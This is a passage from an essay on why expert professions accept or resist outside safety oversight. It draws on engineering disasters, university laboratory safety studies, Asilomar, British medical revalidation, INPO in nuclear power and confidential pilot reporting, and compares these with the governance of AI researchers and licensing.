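Late in 1985 Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals, and he told others on the team. When the Presidential Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In 2003 engineers exchanged worried e-mails about the foam strike, but the messages never reached the managers running Columbia's mission. Other engineers were so reluctant to raise the matter officially that they ran simulated landings with blown tyres after hours.

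Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, opposed the Challenger launch more forcefully than almost anyone. He argued with NASA's managers while his colleagues in Utah conferred, and again after the call ended. The managers told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. But on the call itself he had made only one comment, about the backup seal, and Hardy took it as an argument for launching.

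There are other reasons for such silence besides fear. Vaughan found that some people on the call deferred to those in authority, while others kept quiet because they hadn't worked on the boosters recently. Even Boisjoly thought managers were entitled to make the decision after hearing an engineer's advice. Once he had made his case, he saw no point in doing more. Engineers with this attitude are unlikely to resent a regulator, but they may also give way when a manager is wrong.

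Training engineers to speak up would therefore solve only part of the problem. Boisjoly and Thompson spoke up several times in front of the people making the decision, but nobody outside Thiokol's management had to hear their objections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that leaders in the Navy's nuclear programme ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management must critically examine the decision itself.

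NASA's manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, so engineers who did would have had to contradict their own bosses in front of a customer. Boisjoly said nobody polled him. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

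## How do research scientists treat safety rules in their own laboratories?

A professor who runs a university laboratory has far more freedom than Thiokol's engineers, whose managers could overrule them. The professor, called the principal investigator, chooses the research, raises the money and hires the staff. Students, technicians and postdoctoral researchers do most of the hazardous work. University safety officers inspect the laboratories, but they have much less prestige than the professors and usually understand the experiments less well. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) lists the academic hierarchy among the features that distinguish these laboratories.

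A research group at an AI company can be organized in much the same way. A well-known scientist leads it, junior staff run the experiments, and safety reviewers have less standing than the people they review. But a chemical accident usually injures someone in the laboratory, which gives scientists a personal reason to be careful, while a dangerous AI model might mostly harm people its developers have never met.

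### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was moving tert-butyllithium, a chemical that catches fire on contact with air, between two sealed containers. *Death in the Lab* (Benderly, 2015) reports that her supervisor, the chemistry professor Patrick Harran, had outlined the procedure to her that morning. Some of the liquid spilled from the syringe and set fire to her synthetic sweater. She was wearing goggles and gloves but no lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

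Two months before the fire, university safety staff had inspected the laboratory and told Harran that people there were not wearing lab coats. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) reports that nobody fixed the problems and that the safety staff didn't follow up. After the fire, the state regulator fined UCLA more than $31,000 for three serious violations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*, the regulator also cited the university for failing to address what its own inspection had found.

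Prosecutors then brought felony charges against Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents. In 2012 they dropped the case against the Regents, who agreed to improve safety and fund a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, according to the Daily Bruin's *DA reaches settlement with UC Regents in UCLA lab fire case* (2012). Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA professor reaches settlement in 2008 lab fire case* (2014) reports that he accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and agreed to pay $10,000, do 800 hours of community service and teach chemistry to school students.

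A judge dismissed the charges in 2018, and the case ended without a conviction or a ruling. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described it as probably the first American prosecution over an accident in an academic laboratory. Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case* noted that a trial could have set a precedent for holding university researchers liable for unsafe practices. Professors still learned that a prosecutor might hold them personally responsible for a junior employee's safety.

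After the fire, UCLA said it had greatly increased laboratory inspections and tightened its rules on protective clothing. It also launched a centre for laboratory safety research, which Endocrine News calls the first of its kind in the United States. But more inspections would not have helped Sangji unless someone had also made sure the laboratory acted on the results.

Other scientists seem to have given the matter less weight. Basbug and colleagues report that in 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science announced Harran's nomination as a fellow, an honour that scientists give their peers. It dropped the nomination after Sangji's family objected.

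### Rank, money and violations

To find out why some scientists ignore inspection reports, Basbug and colleagues analysed records for 2006 to 2010 from 236 laboratories at a large American research university. Inspectors visited twice a year and recorded 5,057 violations, from untidiness to faulty fume hoods and missing safety glasses. Each laboratory kept the same inspection team and form throughout, so a change of inspector can't explain the results.

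The laboratories averaged about 6.6 violations each per year. Those run by tenured professors had about 2.3 more than those run by untenured ones, but this gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for funding, so funding seems to have mattered more than rank. Their figures imply that a laboratory with twice the funding of an otherwise similar one had roughly half a violation more per year.

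That difference is small, and there are innocent explanations for it. A rich laboratory may own more chemicals and equipment, which gives inspectors more to find. The researchers adjusted for the number of people and publications, but not for the amount of hazardous material. When they followed the same laboratories over time, violations tended to rise with funding, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual level. The count also treats an untidy bench the same as a faulty fume hood.

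The team also conducted 105 interviews with safety staff, who described three ways in which professors avoided acting on a report. Some said the rules weren't relevant to them, some disputed that a particular finding was dangerous, and some delegated the repair to a student and paid no further attention. One professor who had received the same findings for several years said he hadn't thought they were important. Another was indignant that someone who wasn't on the faculty had emailed him about problems in his laboratory.

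Only a small share of professors behaved like this. The researchers also heard these stories from the staff those professors had ignored, and the professors might have told them differently.

### Which rules do scientists follow when nobody is inspecting?

*Co-opting regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2022) describes a large medical research laboratory with 41 members working under one professor. One author observed the laboratory for 17 months, interviewed 30 members and learned the work as a newcomer would.

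The scientists worried about harm to their bodies, the environment, their experiments and trust among colleagues. Safety law mostly covers the first two. They expected everyone to follow a rule every time if the hazard could cause all four kinds of harm, but relied on their own judgement if it could cause fewer.

A postdoctoral researcher once found a radioactive spill in an oven that he shared with others. The law requires users of radioactive materials to sign a log, but nobody had signed it. He emailed the whole laboratory, and some members started wearing their radiation badges even for work that didn't involve radiation. The person responsible eventually came forward and had to repeat the safety training. The log exists partly so that outside authorities can trace radioactive material, but the scientists used it to hold one another to account.

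The rules required a lab coat for most tasks, but experienced scientists put one on only for work they considered especially dangerous, so a coat was a useful warning to everyone nearby. Wearing one all the time was also the mark of a beginner. Some lab members said that "laboratory coats are for when you are cold," and colleagues teased new students who always wore theirs.

This custom protects people only if they can judge a hazard correctly, which beginners often can't. The laboratory's senior scientist knew this and made newcomers wear coats in the riskiest rooms. Inspectors had reported people working without coats in Harran's laboratory, but it isn't clear whether anyone there thought of coats the same way.

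The scientists followed some rules only for inspections. Fire rules required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, and the senior scientist kept a marked stick to check the shelves before each annual inspection. Afterwards, boxes gradually filled the space again. The rules also banned sucking liquids up by mouth, but the scientists didn't bother to hide their mouth pipettes because they expected the inspectors not to mention them.

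Evans and Silbey conclude that the scientists used regulation to keep control of their own work. They also think this blend of law and expertise made the laboratory's safety practices more resilient. The conclusion about resilience is much less certain, because they studied only one laboratory and didn't compare its injuries with those elsewhere.

The findings suggest that scientists will follow a rule most reliably if it also protects the experiment and their colleagues. Lab members were less consistently concerned about the environment outside the lab. If AI researchers are similar, they may feel free to adapt the rules that exist to protect the public.

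### Authority from taking out the waste

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, found that one group of safety officers at an American university had much more influence than another over the same scientists. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, biosafety officers oversaw biological ones, and 71 laboratories used both kinds of material. Huising shadowed the officers five days a week for four months and returned regularly for almost two years.

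Biosafety officers and health physicists had similar qualifications and formal powers. Biosafety officers approved research plans, gave training and inspected once a year, but left waste and spills to contractors and the laboratories. Health physicists collected waste themselves, delivered supplies and checked floors and sinks for contamination.

| | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
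| Usual visits to a laboratory | At least every two weeks | Once a year |
| Complaints from researchers | 7 | 13 |
| Complaints that reached managers | 0 | 11 |
| Effect on the group | Kept control of its work | Lost control of several tasks |

The health physicists and the biosafety officers both told researchers to keep laboratory doors shut, which annoyed people who had to go in and out with their hands full. The health physicists listened to the grumbling, sympathised and came back to check. The biosafety officers didn't know how unpopular the rule was until complaints reached the managers. They then had to admit that no regulation required it, and the university dropped their version of the rule.

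The health physicists also learned from regular visits where to look for problems. One, with 40 years' experience at Eastern, watched for tension in a laboratory, because scientists close to a discovery or a publication made more mistakes. The biosafety officers read the scientists' papers and hoped to be treated as peers, but the researchers didn't see them that way, and the officers' knowledge of the science gave them less influence than they expected.

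Huising measured how well each group kept its authority, not how many accidents it prevented. The health physicists may also have benefited from being at Eastern longer. They had been there since 1949, and the biosafety officers only since 1977.

Their approach also had a drawback. One health physicist said that when an officer fixed a problem on the spot, there was no record and nobody outside the laboratory knew about it. This saves the researcher embarrassment but prevents anyone else from noticing that the same mistake keeps happening. An officer who depends on researchers' goodwill may eventually overlook things that ought to be reported, which would be a form of capture.

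### What can go down the drain?

Eastern's informal arrangements didn't satisfy the government. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both sides considered all but one minor, and the university had no history of spills or toxic emissions. But nobody could show the inspectors who was responsible for what. To settle the matter, Eastern agreed to create a formal safety management system.

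In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) followed that system for six years. Academic departments hired coordinators, most with only general knowledge of safety, to inspect their laboratories. The university's existing safety specialists were supposed to write down what they knew but were reluctant to help. One asked whether the coordinators would ever be able to do a specialist's job. The specialists had spent years telling scientists what to do, but like many doctors, they disliked having their own expertise turned into a checklist.

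When a researcher asked what could go down the sink, the coordinators consulted scientists, specialists, maintenance workers and even a coordinator's spouse, and got conflicting answers. Some scientists believed that tanks in the basement purified whatever they poured away. This had been true in some buildings, but renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to a new building kept their old habits and taught them to their students.

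The coordinators had a sticker placed above the sinks listing 11 kinds of substance that were safe to pour away. Everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. They were right, but the coordinators preferred a cautious rule that people could follow, because only specialists would have understood a perfect one.

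The EPA returned in the seventh year, accepted that the system worked and lifted its order. Huising and Silbey thought the coordinators succeeded partly because they had free time and little supervision, and partly because they knew the EPA would come back. The two researchers deliberately chose a university whose leaders were strongly committed to the system, so the same arrangement might fail elsewhere. Silbey co-wrote three of these four laboratory studies, and Huising's two describe the same university, so the studies don't independently confirm one another.

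### Asilomar: scientists write their own limits

Scientists have also restricted their own work before anyone required them to. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by combining DNA from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research could resume.

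They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. Scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach. Institutions that broke them could lose their funding, but the guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. The laboratory that Evans and Silbey studied still had to follow the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines more than 30 years later.

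Asilomar's admirers consider it a model of responsible restraint. The scientists paused promising research before anyone had been hurt, and they published their reasons. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than feared.

Critics reply that the people who wanted to do the experiments had decided which risks counted. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Participants mostly discussed how to do the research safely and hardly considered whether the public should have a say in it. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable if someone was hurt. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. Scientists had lobbied against them, and the NIH guidelines made a law seem less urgent.

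Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, undermine the argument that only scientists could have made these decisions. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond those of the NIH. The scientists at Asilomar showed restraint by delaying their own work, but they could probably have shared the decision with outsiders and still been allowed to do the research.

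### Where does an overseer's authority come from?

An overseer can be useful without knowing more science than the scientists. Many of Eastern's researchers were wrong about where their sinks drained, though they knew far more chemistry than the coordinators. The coordinators and health physicists became useful by learning how people actually worked, which required time and access. An evaluator embedded in an AI company might gain influence in the same way, and would face the same temptation to settle problems quietly.

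Good relationships can also help with difficult professors. Basbug and colleagues describe a department head who had repeatedly failed to complete the compulsory online safety training. A coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he worked through it and disputed parts of the text. He learned something about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. A university can't do this for everyone, but it may be worth doing for a senior scientist whom others imitate.

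Some professors ignored even repeated reminders. If a laboratory kept failing inspections, the university could send a third letter threatening to close it and to inform the federal agencies that funded its research. According to the staff, this letter always worked. Its effect depended on professors believing that the university would carry out the threat. The researchers searched the records and found that the university had closed laboratories for financial misconduct or scientific fraud, but never for safety violations.

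## When have professions accepted strict outside oversight?

Until the end of 2008, doctors held most of the seats on the General Medical Council, which licenses and disciplines doctors in Britain. Since then, half of its members have been lay people. In the United States, nuclear companies let engineers from other companies inspect their plants, and pilots report their own mistakes in writing to a government agency. These people are as expert in their work as the surgeons and professors who ignored safety staff, so expertise alone doesn't make a group refuse outside checks.

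### British medicine after Bristol and Shipman

Two scandals in the 1990s did much to discredit the way British doctors regulated themselves. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, surgeons kept operating on babies' hearts even though an unusually high number of the babies died. A public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more died between 1991 and 1995 than would have at a typical hospital. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, had collected figures on the deaths and taken them to senior colleagues, with little effect. The other scandal concerned Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, who murdered about 250 of his patients between 1972 and 1998.

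*Why is UK medicine no longer a self-regulating profession?* (Dixon-Woods, Yeung and Bosk, 2011) explains why a few doctors could discredit the whole system of self-regulation. Patients usually can't tell whether a doctor is competent. In the nineteenth century, the state dealt with this by letting the profession regulate itself, and in return the profession vouched for all its members. Trust between colleagues was enough to keep most doctors good, but it couldn't deal with "bad apples" who were unable or unwilling to meet the profession's standards. The NHS's weak administration didn't stop them either.

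This weakness was as old as the profession, so it can't explain why reform came when it did. Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that the scandals mattered because they coincided with other changes. The public was very angry, critics of the profession had found allies, and since the early 1990s politicians and managers had wanted more control over doctors.

Doctors lost their majority on the General Medical Council (GMC) in stages. In 2001 the GMC agreed to a new council with 19 medical and 14 lay members. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, had lobbied hard to keep a medical majority and fully supported this plan, according to Public Finance's *Doctors agree on format of new regulatory body* (2001).

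Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman inquiry, published her fifth report in December 2004. It examined 23 years of the General Medical Council's procedures for dealing with doctors who might be unfit to practise, according to the Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005). She concluded that the General Medical Council had looked after doctors at the expense of patients. The Independent quotes her recommendation that elected doctors should no longer have an overall majority on the council.

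The government went further and abolished the elections. From January 2009 the council had 12 doctors and 12 lay people, all appointed. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2008* (2008) records that a public consultation on the plan drew only 35 responses, and that 62% opposed the new composition. Many did so because they wanted doctors to keep their majority. Ministers replied that people would doubt the impartiality of a regulator that doctors controlled. The GMC broadly agreed with the change.

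Smith also criticised the GMC's plan to check every doctor periodically. The GMC had voted for such checks in 1999, but she said its proposals for family doctors would not evaluate whether those doctors were fit to practise. The government postponed the scheme, and a revised version, called revalidation, began in December 2012.

Under revalidation, each doctor keeps a portfolio that includes evidence of training, serious incidents and feedback from patients and colleagues, and discusses it at an annual appraisal. Usually every five years, a Responsible Officer advises the GMC on whether the doctor should keep their licence. This officer is normally a senior doctor in the same organisation, often its medical director. Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* that doctors therefore still report to other doctors.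 Although lay people gained half the seats on the council, doctors kept the everyday work of judging members of their profession.

### What did revalidation achieve?

Doctors in England mostly came to accept medical revalidation. *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018), a government-commissioned study, found that the initial resistance had largely faded, though many doctors still doubted the benefits. The share of hospital consultants in England who had an annual appraisal rose from 64% in 2010 to 88% in 2015/16.

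*Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* (Walshe, Boyd and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 374 Responsible Officers. Revalidation had changed how their organisation conducted appraisals, according to 82%, and 34% said that more cases of doctors causing concern had come to light. But 28% had recommended a doctor for revalidation while still having concerns about that doctor. Officers had little choice, because the rules let them recommend renewal, ask for a delay or report that a doctor had not taken part, but not advise against renewal because of poor performance. They had to pursue such cases through separate procedures.

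Whether patients benefited is much less clear. The government's evaluators studied deaths and readmissions among hospital patients with six conditions or operations, such as stroke and hip replacement. Consultants went through revalidation on different dates, so the evaluators could separate its effect from the general improvement in care. They found no effect on quality, even among consultants whose earlier results had been poor. But an effect would have been hard to detect, because for almost every outcome they examined, differences between doctors and between hospitals together explained no more than 11% of the variation. The rest came from chance and differences between patients.

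The GMC paid for a separate evaluation, *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (Archer, Cameron and colleagues, 2018), which included surveys with more than 85,000 participants. A significant minority of doctors said they had changed something after their latest appraisal, mostly the training they chose. The evaluation found no statistical evidence that employers were catching problems earlier and so referring fewer doctors to the GMC.

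Revalidation also had drawbacks. The Department of Health had estimated its cost at £97 million a year, and doctors reported spending an average of 26 hours on their most recent appraisal. Gutacker and colleagues followed 19,334 consultants and found that those awaiting their first recommendation were about 2.3 times as likely to stop NHS practice, at any given time, as consultants had been before the scheme. The risk was still 1.85 times as high after they had passed. The scheme applied to all consultants from the same month, so other changes in the NHS after 2012 may account for part of the increase. Patients of the consultants who left were not clearly more likely to die than patients of those who stayed, so revalidation doesn't seem to have driven out the worst doctors in particular.

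It probably wouldn't have caught Shipman either. He was popular with his patients and could have filled a portfolio as well as anyone.

### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Later that year the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. They already had a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which continued its own inspections.

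INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor belongs to INPO. Members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reports that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people for short visits in 2025.

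INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. The largest teams have 18 to 25 specialists, and a maintenance manager may have to explain a repair to someone who does the same job elsewhere. The team also watches operators handle simulated emergencies. NRC inspectors check whether a plant obeys federal rules, while INPO compares it with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter. INPO then gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive in person.

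The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, which gave each company a strong reason to care how well the others ran their reactors. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives the latest scores, with each company's name, so everyone there could see whose plants had done badly and were putting the other companies at risk.

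INPO now lists the details of a plant's evaluation as information that companies do not share, so the practice Rees saw may have changed. INPO can still put pressure on companies in other ways. The industry's mutual insurer receives the evaluation reports, and the results affect what companies pay for insurance. If a company doesn't respond to criticism, INPO's head can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership.

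Rees did not think embarrassment would have been enough without the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left. Philadelphia Electric could tolerate INPO's criticism as long as the reactors were running.

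The NRC still has this power. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, explains that the NRC rates each reactor every quarter and places it in one of five columns. A reactor in the fifth column has to shut down. In its 2026 assessments, the NRC had no reactors in the third, fourth or fifth columns. INPO also has a policy of making sure the NRC hears about any violation of federal rules that INPO discovers and the company hasn't reported.

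American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, and INPO says that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest levels ever. INPO is not responsible for all of this improvement, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants, operators were gaining experience, and owners earn more money when a reactor runs without interruption.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the highly pressurized water.

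The acid had been accumulating for years. INPO teams visited during that time, and the NRC kept inspectors at the plant, but neither found the damage. The NRC's ratings then indicated a well-run plant.

The NRC had also hesitated to use its strongest sanction. Late in 2001 its staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of December so that the owner, FirstEnergy, could check the reactor's lid for cracks. FirstEnergy wanted more time, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that this decision was strongly influenced by a wish to save the company money, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

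Davis-Besse had almost everything that Rees thought made INPO effective. Skilled peers visited it, its owner stood to lose from any accident in the industry, and a regulator could shut it down. These safeguards didn't help while nobody looked closely at the reactor's lid. In 2003 INPO started special reviews of leaks and corrosion in this type of reactor, and in 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*.

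### Confidential reports from American pilots

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported this to their own company, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

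The FAA wanted to hear about near misses, but it also punished pilots who broke its rules, so pilots had good reason not to report them. It started a reporting programme in April 1975 and agreed that August that NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, would receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can send NASA a safety report. NASA time-stamps the strip of the form that has the sender's name on it, mails it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that might identify someone, then publishes what it learns. The FAA has promised not to ask for names, and it states that nobody has ever breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

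Reporters also get some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of these conditions apply:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
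- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes and accidents. It passes the crime reports to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and the accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators. Air traffic controllers have a separate arrangement for penalties.

A pilot who misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too high gains little by staying silent, because the controller may already have noticed. Filing a report is free and may save the pilot's licence from suspension. The pilots' association AOPA, in *NASA ASRS Reports*, acknowledges that pilots often file for this reason. Offering this protection is a good way to obtain reports, but pilots have less reason to report an error that nobody else could have seen, so the number of reports is a poor count of mistakes and can't show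 whether flying is becoming safer.

The FAA also learns about its own failings through the programme. Reports can describe confusing air traffic control procedures or faulty equipment, and a pilot might hesitate to send such a complaint to the agency responsible.

### Six conditions for acceptance

The three arrangements differ in who does the checking and how much anyone else learns from it.

| | Revalidation | INPO | Aviation reporting |
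|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the work | Usually a senior doctor in the same organisation | INPO staff and people from other nuclear companies | NASA staff, from the reporter's own account |
| Who sees the results | The GMC receives a recommendation | The plant's owner and the industry's insurer | The public, without names |
| Strongest sanction | Loss of the doctor's licence | Suspension from INPO, or closure by the NRC | Ordinary FAA penalties if the protection doesn't apply |

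In all three cases, experts eventually accepted more scrutiny. Features these cases share may also be common where experts refused it, so each condition below comes with a case that counts against it.

1. **A public failure.** Bristol, Three Mile Island and the 1974 air crash each made it hard for insiders to argue that existing checks were good enough. But biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments at Asilomar before anyone had been hurt. A disaster also doesn't guarantee reform, since NASA set up a safety office after Challenger without giving it the authority that investigators had recommended.

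2. **Shared consequences.** Nuclear companies accepted criticism from one another because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. British doctors had less to fear from a colleague's disgrace. The government's evaluators of revalidation looked at opinion polls and found that trust in doctors had remained high, and doctors went along with revalidation anyway. When the state can make a check compulsory, a profession may accept it without feeling much collective danger.

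3. **Overseers with credible expertise.** A plant manager can't easily dismiss a visitor who runs the same equipment elsewhere, and revalidation may have met less resistance because doctors carry it out. The coordinators at Eastern are a counterexample, since they got scientists to follow a rule about waste without being specialists.

4. **Independently collected data.** In the Keystone programme, infection-control staff from outside each intensive care unit counted its infections, so doctors had less room to dispute a bad result. INPO's teams also watch operators for themselves. Revalidation, however, depends on portfolios that doctors assemble, and the aviation programme depends entirely on what people choose to report. Experts may find it easier to accept a check when they supply the evidence. Independent data matters more for finding out whether the work is safe.

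5. **Protected reporting.** Pilots report mistakes to NASA that they would probably hide from the FAA, and INPO believes that plant staff speak frankly because its reports stay private. But protection from punishment would not have satisfied the English doctors who told Waring that they didn't want managers judging their work.

6. **A sanction in reserve.** Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO until the NRC closed its plant, and professors who had ignored every other reminder gave in when their university threatened to close their laboratories. At Davis-Besse, though, the NRC had the power to close the plant and negotiated over the date. Sanctions can also cause resentment, and earlier penalties made some English staff distrust Matching Michigan.

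Some of these conditions conflict. A regulator that frequently imposes sanctions will receive fewer honest reports, which is why the FAA gave NASA the job of collecting them. INPO and the NRC divide the work similarly. INPO receives information in confidence and gives advice, while the NRC publishes its ratings and can force a company to act.

The conditions also explain why professions accept oversight better than they explain whether it improves safety. Revalidation, for example, became a normal part of doctors' working lives without any measurable benefit to patients. Experts may stop complaining about an oversight scheme because they have come to trust it or because it requires very little of them.

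### Do peers go easy on one another?

Capture is the main objection to letting peers do the checking. George Stigler, an American economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Peers can be captured without being corrupt, because they trained in the same places as the people they check, sympathise with their difficulties and may later want a job from them.

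INPO looks vulnerable to capture. The companies it inspects fund and govern it, and many of its inspectors will return to those companies after 18 to 24 months. Its advisory council of outsiders can only give advice. Outsiders can't easily judge whether INPO is too lenient, because it keeps its evaluations private and expects members not to use them in court. Smith's criticism of the GMC showed the risk of letting a profession supply most of its own judges. A Responsible Officer may still have to judge a colleague of many years.

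Government inspectors can also fail, as the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The NRC was independent of the company that ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and had the legal power to shut it down, but let it keep running. Officials who know less than the people they inspect may even be easier to mislead than peers, because they have to rely on those people's explanations. Replacing peers with civil servants would remove some conflicts of interest, but it could also remove the people most likely to notice that an explanation makes no sense.

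Peers can also have good reasons to be strict. An INPO inspector on loan from another company knows that an accident at the plant could cause their own company to lose its reactors. This argument is much weaker in medicine. A Responsible Officer who approves a mediocre surgeon will probably never suffer for it, and one who objects may face months of conflict with a colleague. Whether peer oversight works therefore depends partly on what the peers stand to lose by being too lenient.

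The best reply to the objection is to let peers examine the work but give someone else the power to act. Some researchers have suggested a similar division for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. These include proposals for private auditors to check companies' governance and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the models where safety is most at stake.

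Two overseers are better than one only if they don't rely on the same information. The NRC's ratings use operating data that INPO collects from the companies. This saves everyone work, but a mistake in the data could mislead both organisations. The NRC could guard against this by inspecting a few randomly chosen plants soon after INPO has scored them, without seeing the scores, and then comparing the results.

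## Are AI researchers a profession, and do they want outside oversight?

AI research lacks most of the usual marks of a profession, including licensing. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so a researcher who loses their job at OpenAI can start work at a rival the following week, whereas a British doctor who loses their licence has to stop practising medicine.

| | Doctor in Britain | Researcher at a frontier AI developer |
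|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required | None |
| Duty to a client | The patient's interests come first | Works for an employer and may never meet the people a model affects |
| Shared code | The General Medical Council's standards | Voluntary codes from computing societies |
| Discipline | The council can end a career | An employer can fire someone, and another can hire them |

### Why principles worked better in medicine

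By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI developers lack four things that make such principles useful to doctors.

First, doctors share an aim, the patient's health, while companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. Second, medicine has a long history of correcting its standards after scandals. The Nuremberg Code, for example, followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. Third, hospitals have ethics committees and review boards that turn a vague principle into a decision about a particular case. An AI developer who promises to be "fair" has to work out alone what that means. Fourth, patients can sue for malpractice and medical boards can take away licences, but the main computing societies can only expel a member,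 who can keep working.

Codes of ethics change behaviour only when organisations actively enforce them, according to a review that Mittelstadt cites. Mittelstadt also cites a study in which a computing society's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students.

The fourth point is now partly out of date, since the European Union and California have given large AI developers legal duties. But those duties apply to companies, and individual researchers still have no licence that could be revoked for ignoring a safety standard.

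Medicine also regulated itself less well than this comparison suggests. Licences, a code and a disciplinary council did not stop the surgeons at Bristol, and they helped doctors keep outsiders from judging their work. AI researchers have no such monopoly to defend, which might make them easier to oversee, but they also have no professional body to support them if they refuse an employer's order.

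### The licence that hardly any programmers wanted

The United States has already tried licensing software engineers, starting with Texas in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, one of the two main computing societies, opposed licensing. It argued that the field didn't yet know enough about what makes software safe, so a licence would give the public false assurance. The other main society, the IEEE Computer Society, supported licensing and helped create a national exam, which began in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five rounds, and the council of state licensing boards dropped it after April 2019.

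Programmers had little reason to take the exam. Most American states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence, and software companies didn't ask for one. Doctors had accepted licensing partly because it kept competitors out, but good programmers could already find well-paid work.

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) proposes licensing AI engineers. They would need accredited degrees and have to follow a code written by a body of fellow engineers. That body could suspend them, and people harmed by careless work could sue them for malpractice. She argues that engineers would be more likely to follow standards they helped set, and could update them faster than a legislature could.

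She argues that a licence would protect engineers from their managers. A hospital can't order a surgeon to commit malpractice. Similarly, a licensed AI engineer could refuse to skip a safety test to meet a launch date, and the company would risk a lawsuit if it insisted. Robert Lund might have found it harder to withdraw his objection the night before the Challenger launch if doing so could have cost him the right to work as an engineer.

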